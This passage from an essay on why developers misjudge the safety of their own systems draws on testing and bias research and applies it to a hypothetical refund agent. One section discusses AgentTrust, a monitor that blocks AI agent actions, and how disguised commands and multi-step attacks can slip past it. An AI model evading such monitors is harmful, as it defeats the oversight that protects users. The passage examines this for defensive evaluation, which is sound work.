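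In *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), Glenford Myers advised programmers to avoid testing their own programs, and organisations to avoid testing theirs. He defined testing as running a program with the intention of finding errors, and thought that someone who had just spent weeks building a program would struggle to start trying to break it. He also pointed out that a programmer who has misunderstood the specification will probably misunderstand it the same way when writing the tests.

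This second reason would apply even to a programmer with no vanity. Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the engineer thinks the period starts on the day of purchase. She writes the agent's instructions that way and tests whether it refuses a customer who bought a coat 35 days ago. The agent refuses and she records a pass, but the coat arrived 25 days ago, so the customer is entitled to a refund. More tests by the same engineer would also pass, because she would judge them by the same mistaken rule. Tests miss hazards that nobody thought of for a similar reason.

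Myers did not apply the rule to debugging, which means tracing and fixing a known error. He thought the original programmer did that more efficiently. He based the rule mainly on experience and argument, and it is stricter than the later evidence supports.

### Tests that expect success

A positive test checks that a program works when someone uses it as intended. For example, a customer with a valid order asks the refund agent for her 40 euros. A negative test gives the program something it should reject, such as a request to send the refund for someone else's order to a new bank account. A team that runs mostly positive tests learns whether its agent is useful but learns much less about whether it is safe.

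The preference for positive tests also appears outside software. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. A typical student guessed that the numbers had to rise by two, proposed 8, 10, 12, heard that it fitted, and became more confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so proposing 1, 2, 50 would have shown the student that the guess was wrong. Only six students named the rule correctly at their first attempt.

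Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) found the same habit in people testing software, in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*. Participants at every level of expertise favoured positive tests, though experts did so less. Related experiments by the same group suggested that a more complete specification also reduces the habit. In *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias in functional software testing*, Salman, Turhan and Vegas (2019) asked 42 graduate students to design tests from a written specification. The students showed the same habit, producing significantly more tests that conformed to the specification than tests that departed from it. The researchers expected time pressure to make this worse but found no sign that it did, though with 42 participants they could have missed a modest effect.

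Gül Çalıklı and Ayşe Bener examined whether the habit of seeking confirmation affects real products. In a 2010 study, they gave reasoning tests based on Wason's work to 36 employees of a European telecommunications company and 28 graduate students. Skill in logical reasoning made a difference to how strongly people sought confirmation, but experience in development or testing did not. Developers and testers with more of this bias tended to work on code with more defects. This is only a correlation, and people who reason poorly may write worse code for other reasons.

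Positive testing is often sensible. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that a positive test can refute a belief as well as support it. If the agent refuses a valid refund, the team learns that something is wrong. Positive tests miss errors outside the cases the tester considers normal, which is where most of the refund agent's dangers lie. If only 60 of the team's 300 clean conversations contained an improper request, the team should use 60 in the rule of three for those requests. The agent could then be granting up to 3/60, or 5%, of them.

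This problem also affects people who test code they didn't write. The students in Salman and colleagues' study had not written the program they were designing tests for, but they still favoured tests that should pass. If the refund team gives a separate tester its agent and a description of what it should do, she may spend most of her time confirming that the agent matches the description.

### Spreadsheets and confidence

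Spreadsheets are well suited to comparing people's confidence in their work with its accuracy, because a checker can go through every formula. In a 1987 experiment by Polly Brown and John Gould, nine experienced users built three spreadsheets each. The users were quite confident that their spreadsheets were accurate, but 44% contained errors.

*What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (Raymond Panko, 1998) reports that careful audits found errors in roughly nine out of ten spreadsheets used in business. It also describes an experiment in which students estimated the chance that the spreadsheet they had just built contained an error. Their median estimate was 10%, but more than 80% of the spreadsheets had one.

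Careful people can misjudge their own work because small chances of error accumulate across many parts. Suppose someone gets each spreadsheet formula right 98% of the time and her spreadsheet has 100 formulas. If the errors are independent, the chance that every formula is right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. She knows she rarely makes mistakes, so she wrongly concludes that the whole spreadsheet is probably correct. An engineer who assembles an AI agent from dozens of instructions, tools and permissions can make the same mistake.

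Panko's students are more like developers than people bidding for origami are, because the students were judging whether their own technical work was correct. But they were students doing an exercise, and unlike most developers, they gave their estimates before anyone had tested their work.

### The case for testing one's own work

Nobody in software engineering follows Myers's rule completely. Programmers test small pieces of code as they write them, and stopping would be wasteful. The author knows which parts were difficult and which shortcuts she took, so she can aim her tests at them. She can run a test a minute after writing the code, and if it fails, she usually knows where to look. A separate tester has to learn the system first and then persuade somebody to fix what she finds.

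Mäntylä, Itkonen and Iivonen examined the defect databases of three software companies in *Who tested my software?* (2012). Teams fixed a larger share of the defects reported by developers than of those reported by any other group, and the smallest share of those reported by specialised testers. Developers may report more important defects, or colleagues may take their reports more seriously. Either way, an outsider's discovery of a problem makes the product safer only if someone fixes it.

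*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2017) examined 171 projects and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to fix errors that had remained longer. This weakens a common argument for having authors test early, because many engineers believe that delay makes errors much harder to fix. With an AI agent, however, the harm an error does to customers before anyone finds it matters more than the effort of fixing it.

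Experiments that compare how many errors a program's author and a stranger each find in it appear to be very rare. The closest comparisons involve whole projects, and their results conflict. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory had an independent group check two flight-software projects and compared them with two similar earlier ones. *A Practical Experience with Independent Verification and Validation* (Page, McGarry and Card, 1984) reported that the independent checking neither helped the process nor improved the product. Four projects are too few to show that independent checking never helps, but the result is evidence against assuming that it always does.

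Selby, Basili and Baker (1987) obtained a more favourable result in *Cleanroom Software Development*. Fifteen three-person teams wrote the same system. Ten used a method that forbade them to run their own code, so they had to check it by reading and leave testing to others. Their products met the requirements more completely and passed a higher share of the final tests than those of the other five teams. But the method also changed how the teams specified and designed the software, so the improvement may not be due to separate testing.

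A third study supported developers checking their own work. *Quality Experience* (Prechelt, Schmeisky and Zieris, 2016) observed three teams that built commercial web portals, two of which had no separate testers. Developers in those two teams felt responsible for quality, released small changes often and watched closely how users got on with them. The paper concluded that, for suitable kinds of software, handing work to testers would slow this feedback more than it would improve the product. This may not apply to the shop's agent, because developers can fix a broken button on a web portal within minutes, but the shop may never recover money that the agent has sent to a thief.

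The evidence therefore supports a narrower rule than Myers's. Developers should test their own code first and often, since they find ordinary faults quickly. Their tests deserve less trust when the same misunderstanding could have shaped both the code and the tests, or when the first failure in use would do serious harm.

### What helps without outsiders

Telling people to be unbiased does very little. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) showed this with students who held strong views on the death penalty. The students read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they do not. Normally people accept the study they like, find fault with the other and end up with more extreme views than before. This still happened when students were told to be as objective as possible, but not when they were told to ask themselves whether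 they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

This strategy, called considering the opposite, takes a developer a few minutes. After 300 clean conversations, the refund engineer can ask what she would have thought of the same test if the agent had paid three strangers. If she would have complained that the scenarios were unrealistic, she should have the same doubts about the clean result. Similarly, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) that people became better at judging how likely their answer to a quiz question was to be right when they wrote down a reason it might be wrong. Writing down a supporting reason did not help.

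Asking people for too many reasons why they might be wrong can make them more confident that they are right. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker had people list either two or ten ways a historical war might have ended differently. Those asked for ten struggled, and apparently took this to mean that the real outcome had been likely all along. Similarly, if an engineer is asked for twenty ways her agent could fail and can only think of six, she may end up more confident in it than when she started.

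Explaining how a system works is a less certain remedy. Meyers and colleagues found that it lowers people's opinion of their own understanding, but it may not change their decisions. An influential experiment suggested that people adopt more moderate political views after trying to explain how a policy would work. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two later attempts to reproduce this result, both of which failed.

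In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2003), Panko tried to make developers less confident and more accurate by giving them information about past errors, and called the method modestly successful. Most people in such experiments still produce spreadsheets with errors.

Checklists have shown better results, though in a weaker study design. In the Personal Software Process, a training course, engineers record their own mistakes and then review each new program against a checklist based on them. Hayes and Over (1997) analysed data from 298 engineers who took the course. By the end, the density of defects left for testing had fallen by a factor of about 2.5, and the engineers were no less productive. The study had no control group, and the course also taught planning and design, so the checklists may account for only part of the improvement. A checklist based on past mistakes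 also does little to help a team building its first agent.

Delay should help when developers miss errors because they know the work too well. The proofreading experiments suggest that an author who puts her work aside for two weeks will read it more as a stranger would. But few teams can wait that long before a release, and an engineer who has misunderstood the refund policy will still misunderstand it two weeks later. Many teams now use an AI model to check their work instead, which creates other problems when a similar model wrote it.

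Instructions to look for faults have limits too. Even people who read a text only to find errors caught fewer in predictable words. For an agent, a more promising instruction is to write a fixed share of negative tests. In *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD* (2013), Čaušević and colleagues studied professional developers who tested their own code. The developers wrote mostly positive tests, although their negative tests detected defects better. A quota would at least make the refund engineer test for ways to steal from her own shop, but she would still choose which ones to test.

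## Why tests miss what the designer did not think of

Suppose the shop sells gift cards. A thief can buy a coat with a stolen gift card, return the coat, and ask for the money in his bank account. Nobody on the refund team thought about gift cards, so the team gave the agent no rule against such refunds and included none in its 300 test conversations. The agent passes those tests, and another 3,000 by the same people would miss the problem too.

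This is a shared blind spot, a hazard that neither the design nor the tests cover because the same people, or people who think alike, produced both. It can affect even developers who aren't fond of the agent and don't favor tests they expect it to pass. An engineer who spends all day trying to steal from her own shop will still miss this theft if she doesn't think of gift cards. If she doesn't foresee a hazard, she may write neither the rule that could prevent it nor the test that could catch it if the rule failed.

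### Missing branches

To estimate the risk of something too new to have an accident record, engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Someone has to decide which branches to include. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) describes an experiment they had published two years earlier, which tested whether people notice missing branches.

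Students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, and estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine trouble and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". The 93 students who saw it attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but the students estimated 14.0%. A further 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and estimated 22.7% when the figure should have been 61.1%.

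In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. This result is more worrying for a safety assessment because it suggests that leaving hazards off a list can make the whole system look safer.

The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Sixteen mechanics who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches put "all other problems" at 21.5%. Judging by the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. Experience may help somewhat without solving the problem, though the groups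 were small.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of the causes, they may assign them to a remaining branch, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Failure to think of the causes was the clearest explanation, and uncertainty about where a cause belonged could add to it. Trust in the author should matter less when a developer draws up her own list. But a hazard she couldn't think of while writing the list will be just as hard to think of when she checks whether the list is complete.

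Professional engineers have made the same mistake with serious consequences. Slovic and colleagues collected cases that include the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. They also include the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency cooling systems in case some failed. The electrical cables for the safety systems were not kept apart, and a single fire damaged all five.

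### The inside view

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguish two ways to forecast in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Someone who takes the inside view thinks about the details of the case at hand, including its plan and the obstacles she can foresee. Someone who takes the outside view ignores most of those details and asks how similar cases turned out.

Their main example is Kahneman's project to write a school curriculum on decision making. After about a year, the team members each estimated how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. The team included an expert on curriculum development, who was then asked to recall comparable teams. About 40% of them had never finished, and the others had taken between seven and ten years. Kahneman's project took eight more years. The expert had known how the other teams fared when the estimates were made,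 but nobody had thought to use that information.

The refund team takes the inside view when it finds a safeguard for each hazard on its list and concludes that the agent is safe. To take the outside view, it could ask how many comparable agents did something harmful in their first month that their developers had not listed. If six out of ten did, the team should expect a roughly even or higher chance that its own agent will too, even though it can't name the hazard.

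This gives the team a better estimate but doesn't show it what to fix. It also depends on finding comparable cases, which is difficult when the technology is new and companies rarely publish their failures. The team could start with its own past launches and count the problems that weren't on any list.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers developed N-version programming to guard against one team's blind spots. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority's answer counts. If each program fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together only once in a million cases.

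Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a 28th program that had already passed extensive checks.

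Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the tests right. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees, and the 200 acceptance tests did not reveal the mistake. About half of the faults the researchers found affected two or more programs. Working at different universities did not prevent shared faults, since the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both. Experience did not prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

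Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, and that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, as testing proceeds, a growing share of the remaining mistakes would be ones that a second person is also likely to make.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment for years. Some said it was unrealistic because most of the programmers had little professional experience and did not have to follow a set development method. The researchers replied that the acceptance tests were demanding and the finished programs highly reliable. Some critics also thought the researchers had claimed more than they had. The researchers rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for this one problem, and wrote that their result did not mean the method never works.

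*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An engineer can therefore expect a second or third version to help, but she can't work out how safe a particular combination is by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

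Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus used separately developed software in its A320 airliner, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Separation would have restricted conversations between software engineers and systems engineers, which are an important way to find mistakes in the requirements.

The experiment also produced evidence against the idea that people overrate what they build. Of the 21 programmers who estimated their programs' reliability, 15 guessed less than 99%, which was too low in every case. But multiplying the programs' failure rates to estimate their reliability in combination would have given a far too optimistic result.

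### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

A year before the experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*, had shown mathematically why separate programs fail together. Imagine all the programs that competent people might write to a given specification. For each input *x*, let the difficulty θ(*x*) be the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. Two programs written separately will then both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

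P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs between inputs. Someone who assumes independence uses only (E[θ])² and leaves out the variance. Since the variance can't be negative, and is zero only if every input is equally difficult, that person will practically always underestimate how often both programs fail.

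Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs. In the example, both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many, because most failures occur on a few inputs that most programs get wrong.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, A and B, which may find different inputs difficult:

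P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are difficult for A tend to be difficult for B. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easy for B, in which case A and B fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same algebra works for building a system and testing it. For each hazard, let *d* be the chance that the designers leave it in the system and *t* the chance that the tests miss it. If, for any given hazard, luck in the design has no bearing on luck in the tests, then

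P(left in and missed) = E[*d*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*d*, *t*)

A shared blind spot makes the covariance positive, because the hazards that the designers overlook are the ones that their tests overlook too.

Suppose an agent has 100 possible hazards, of which its team foresees 80. The figures are invented, but they show how much the covariance can matter:

| | 80 foreseen hazards | 20 unforeseen hazards | All 100 |
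|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the design leaves a hazard in | 5% | 50% | 14% on average |
| Hazards left in | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Chance that the tests miss a hazard | 10% | 90% | 26% on average |
| Hazards left in and missed | 0.4 | 9 | 9.4 |

A manager who knows only the averages would multiply 14% by 26% and expect 3.64 hazards to reach customers. The covariance adds another 5.76, so the true expectation is 9.4. Although the tests catch 74% of hazards on average, they catch only about a third of those that are in the system.

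Suppose an outsider tests the agent instead. She also misses 26% of hazards, but she is as likely to miss one the team foresaw as one it didn't. She therefore misses 3.64 of the 14 remaining hazards. If she and the team both test the agent, she misses 26% of the 9.4 hazards the team misses, which leaves 2.44 undetected.

The outsider helps more by thinking differently from the team than by adding a second check. A second tester with the team's own strengths and weaknesses would reduce the 9.4 hazards that get past the team only to 8.14, because he would also miss 90% of the unforeseen ones. An outsider who was clearly worse than the team, and missed 40% of both foreseen and unforeseen hazards, would reduce the number to 3.76. The best choice would be someone who is strong where the team is weak. If she missed 30% of the hazards the team foresaw and 10% of those it didn't, she would still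 miss 26% overall, but only 1.02 hazards would get past both her and the team.

Real outsiders are unlikely to spread their misses so evenly. Knight and Leveson's students made many of the same mistakes even though they had never worked together, so most outsiders will probably fall between 2.44 and 8.14. Littlewood and colleagues add that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. A team also can't calculate its own covariance, because it doesn't know which hazards it has failed to foresee. The formula is more useful for choosing a second tester than for predicting how many hazards will remain.

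### What AI developers worry about and what goes wrong

*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that AI developers' concerns differ from the failures that later occur. The researchers interviewed 18 people who, like the refund team, build products on models they mostly did not train. They then asked 86 others to rate eight safety concerns from 1 to 5, and sorted 874 incidents from a public database under the same eight headings.

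The three concerns the developers rated lowest were the three most common kinds of incident. These were irresponsible and unintended use, unreliable models, and harmful or biased output. Irresponsible and unintended use, such as relying on a system for decisions it was never meant to make, got the lowest rating, 4.21, but played a part in 30.9% of the incidents. The developers gave their highest rating, 4.56, to harmful or private content in fine-tuning data, which played a part in 7.6%.

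The ratings were close together, and 81% of respondents still considered unintended use very or extremely important, so the comparison does not show that developers worry about the wrong things. The database relies largely on what the public can see, so a car that runs a red light is much more likely to appear in it than a flaw in a training set. The developers surveyed had not necessarily built any of the systems involved, and Gao and colleagues treat the comparison as an indication of direction only. It agrees with the finding by Rao and colleagues that model documentation includes too little about malicious use.

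The survey also suggests why the covariance might be positive for AI products. Respondents tested for misuse less often than they tested how the model behaved (2.94 versus 3.22 on a four-point frequency scale). Of the practices they rated, the least common was collecting users' feedback about safety, one of the few ways to learn about a hazard that nobody on the team has imagined.

### Choosing the version with the best score

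Tests can mislead even a team that has thought of every hazard, if the team uses them to choose between versions. Suppose the refund team writes ten versions of the agent's instructions and tests each on 100 cases. All ten have a true failure rate of 5%, so a typical version fails five times, but some fail fewer by chance. The team picks the version with the fewest failures, on average about two, and reports a failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%.

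Nobody has cheated, and each of the ten scores was a fair estimate when the team obtained it. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. They showed that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average, because the winner has probably been lucky. The best-scoring version is still the most sensible choice, but its score is probably too high.

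Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what one would have expected before the test, and moving it further when the test is noisier. For the refund team, the average of all ten scores, about 5%, would be a much better guide than the winner's 2%. Larger tests also help. With 10,000 cases per version, the winner's measured failure rate would typically be about 4.7%. If one version really is much safer than the others, it will usually win because it is safer, and its score will be closer to its true failure rate.

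A simpler remedy is a sealed test set, which nobody uses until the team has made its final choice. On 100 sealed cases the winning version would fail about five times, because its earlier luck has no influence on new cases. But the team can easily lose this protection if it dislikes the result, changes the instructions and runs the sealed cases again. It is then selecting on those cases too, and after ten rounds the measured failure rate may be back at 2%. Published test cases can also end up in the training data of later models.

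How much harm repeated use does in practice is less clear. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new pictures for an image-recognition test that researchers had reused for years. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, but the models that had done best on the old test generally did best on the new one. Recht and colleagues thought the drop was more likely due to slightly harder pictures than to years of selecting models by their scores on the old test.

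Sealing a test set also does not help catch hazards that are missing from it. If the refund team writes the sealed cases itself, those cases will not include gift cards either.

### A safety tool and its author's tests

Both problems appear in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), which presents a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and decides whether to allow it, warn about it, block it or refer it for review. Yang built the program and wrote its test scenarios, and openly discusses the danger of "self-refereeing", in which a test favours a system because the same people developed both.

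Yang used an initial set of 300 scenarios to develop the program's rules, and also decided the right answer to each. An early version with 22 rules gets 44.3% of them right, and a later one with 86 rules gets 97.7%. Much of this improvement is presumably real, but scenarios that guided the rules can't show how well the rules handle other scenarios. Four further rules recognise made-up web addresses that appear in the scenarios. They raise the current version's score from 95.0% to 97.0%, and Yang sensibly treats the lower figure as the main result.

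As a further safeguard, Yang froze the rules and wrote another 630 scenarios. But when a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the count. The program's score of 96.7% on this second set therefore includes scenarios it had failed before Yang added rules for them, and Yang states that it is not a result on unseen cases.

Yang also switched off parts of the program one at a time. One part decodes disguised commands. Switching it off made no difference on the 300 original scenarios, which included few such commands. On the 630 later scenarios, it raised the share of dangerous actions the program failed to stop from 6.4% to 15.7%. With only the original set, Yang could not have told whether this protection worked.

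Another part looks for attacks spread over several steps, each harmless by itself. Switching it off did not change the results on either set, because every scenario tests a single action. Yang had foreseen these attacks and built a defence against them, but none of the 930 scenarios tests whether it works. Yang acknowledges the gap and plans a new set of multi-step scenarios.

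## How incentives and commitment bend a safety judgment

A team that has foreseen a hazard and tested for it still has to decide what the results mean. Suppose that, in a test two days before launch, the refund agent sends 40 euros to a bank account whose holder has a different surname from the customer. The customer may have just married, or the agent may have paid a thief, and the engineer can't tell which from the transcript. If she counts the payment as harmful, the launch will be delayed, but if she attributes it to odd test data, the launch will go ahead.

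### Wanting one answer more than the other

Psychologists call reasoning motivated when a person's wishes affect how she reaches a conclusion. According to *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), people who want to be accurate think harder and use the methods they consider best, while people who want a particular conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it. Someone who hopes to succeed at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures, without noticing that she could have argued the opposite equally well.

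Kunda adds that people accept the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade an impartial observer. No engineer could convince herself that an agent was safe if it stole from one customer in ten. An engineer's wishes influence her judgment more when the evidence is thin or ambiguous, as it usually is for rare harms.

According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, showed that the second question can make people reason better. They used a questionnaire to class 44 students as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their feelings were. The students then heard an invented hypothesis that everyone of one lability type in a group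 of monks and rabbis had died early. Each of four cards stood for one man, with his type on one side and whether he died early or late on the other. The students saw one side of each card and had to test the hypothesis by choosing two to turn over.

The right choices were the man of the type in question and the man who had died late, because only they could disprove the hypothesis. Among students who felt threatened because their own type supposedly died early, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others.

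A team that scrutinizes only bad results can underestimate how often its system causes harm, even if every correction it makes is right. Suppose a program scores 300 test conversations and flags ten as harmful. Four of the ten are false alarms, but the program also missed four harmful conversations among the 290 it passed, so the true total is ten. The team rechecks only the flagged conversations, removes the four false alarms, and reports six, which is less accurate than the original count of ten.

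Checking surprising results first is partly reasonable, though. An engineer with good reason to think her agent works should suspect a fault in the test when the agent fails it. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s explained most of the early evidence for motivated reasoning this way, as the effect of people's earlier beliefs rather than their wishes. Experiments that randomly assign people to a side largely rule out this explanation, because the two sides start with the same beliefs on average.

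### Being given a side

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997) had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a motorcycle accident. One student in each pair played the injured plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a real judge had awarded based on the same evidence, with a reward for guessing well. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 more than the defendants', and 35% of the pairs failed to settle.

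The students' sense of fairness shifted as well. In an earlier experiment with the same case, published in 1993, plaintiffs named a fair settlement about $17,700 higher than defendants did. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people weighing information selectively. Students who learned their side only after reading the evidence disagreed much less. An engineer knows her side before she sees any results, but she can still decide how to score a payment to a different surname before she sees one.

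Telling students about the bias didn't reduce it. They expected it in their opponents but not in themselves, as Pronin and colleagues' work on the bias blind spot would predict. But when Babcock and colleagues asked students to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap between the guesses fell to $4,676 and only 4% of the pairs failed to settle.

Optimism may help a negotiator bargain. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people can put their role aside once it no longer helps them. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser to each. The advisers gave their clients an opinion of the company's value, then gave the researchers a private estimate. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a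 panel of experts.

On average, the sellers' advisers privately estimated $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Some advisers received a flat fee, while others earned more if their clients did well. The form of payment did not significantly affect the private estimates, although with only 56 advisers the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but not by how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these amounts explain about $1 million of a $7.8 million gap. In a second, similar experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts', and 25% were right. If developers are like these advisers, an engineer who tries to correct for her bias will correct too little.

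Moore and colleagues also tested professionals, giving difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference was small, but it came from one line of instructions, and the auditors had nothing to gain either way. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without realising it.

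These results suggest that removing a launch bonus would not be enough to make an engineer impartial, because she would still be on the agent's side.

### Staying with a decision

A developer's position becomes harder to abandon once she has made decisions based on it. In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a manager investing research money in one of a company's two divisions. Some chose the division themselves, while others inherited a previous manager's choice. After learning how that division had done, the students divided another $20 million between the two divisions. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13.1 million, compared with about $9.4 million from those who had inherited the choice.

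A failing division may well need more money, but that was equally true for both groups. Staw concluded that this escalation of commitment, one of the biases on Critch's list, happens partly because people want to justify their earlier choice.

Software projects seem prone to escalating commitment. In 1995 the information-systems researcher Mark Keil described a computer company that spent more than a decade on a program to help its salespeople write error-free orders, although few of them used it. Keil and two colleagues later surveyed people who audit information systems, and estimated from their answers that 30% to 40% of software projects escalate to some degree. But the auditors were judging with hindsight, and a project that ends badly can look like escalation even if continuing was a sensible gamble.

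Money already spent on a system should not affect the decision whether to finish it. Suppose the shop has spent 400,000 euros on its agent and needs another 50,000 to finish it. It expects the agent to save 120,000 euros and cost customers 100,000. Finishing would leave the shop and its customers 30,000 euros worse off in total, whether the shop has already spent 400,000 euros or nothing. But a manager who persuaded the board to spend the 400,000 has a motive to judge the estimate of customer losses too high. She might approve another patch after each bad test and never ask whether the agent should be making payments at all.

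### Warnings that did no harm

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not intended hot gas to reach them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring, and they found more damage after later flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided that the joint had enough safety margin, and approved the next flight. The success of that flight then made the damage look acceptable.

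Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept something their own standards once ruled out. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, gave an example. On one flight, gas eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and NASA took this to mean the ring had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

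The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the rules and believed the joint was an acceptable risk, because years of earlier decisions had made it seem so. She rejected the view that the managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

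A few harmless errors are very weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Suppose the shop's agent has sent four refunds to the wrong person and all four people returned the money. If *q* is the chance that a recipient keeps it, the probability of four returns is (1 − *q*)⁴, which stays above 5% until *q* reaches about 53%. So the shop knows that its agent pays the wrong people, and it can't rule out that half of such errors will lose it the money.

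People tend to count a lucky escape as a success. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, some with NASA staff, participants rated a manager whose space mission escaped disaster by luck almost as highly as one whose mission went smoothly.

Teams have to learn to ignore some anomalies, or they would never launch anything, but it matters whether they can explain why an anomaly did no harm. The four wrong refunds may have been harmless because the bank automatically reverses payments to a mismatched name, which the shop can check. But if they were harmless only because four strangers were honest, the shop has no safeguard.

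### What builders and users of agents report

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers, who described several of these pressures. When ranking the risks of their own products, 14 considered how robust they believed the system to be, and they tended to give a risk lower priority if they trusted the relevant components. One worried less about an agent inventing calls to its tools because the team used a well-known technique and because its agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models".

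Twenty-two of the 35 also said that safeguards added engineering work, 12 mentioned losses in the agent's performance and nine mentioned time pressure. Fifteen described limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to fall outside their job. One said that the engineer's task was to make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, and that the organisation was responsible for whatever remained.

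The interviews can't show that these answers reflect motivated reasoning, because nobody measured whether the developers' confidence was misplaced. A good engineer should give less attention to a risk that a tested safeguard already covers, and Lee and colleagues say the developers based their trust on available evidence. The costs were presumably real too. The researchers would have had to compare each ranking with what the agent went on to do to find overestimation.

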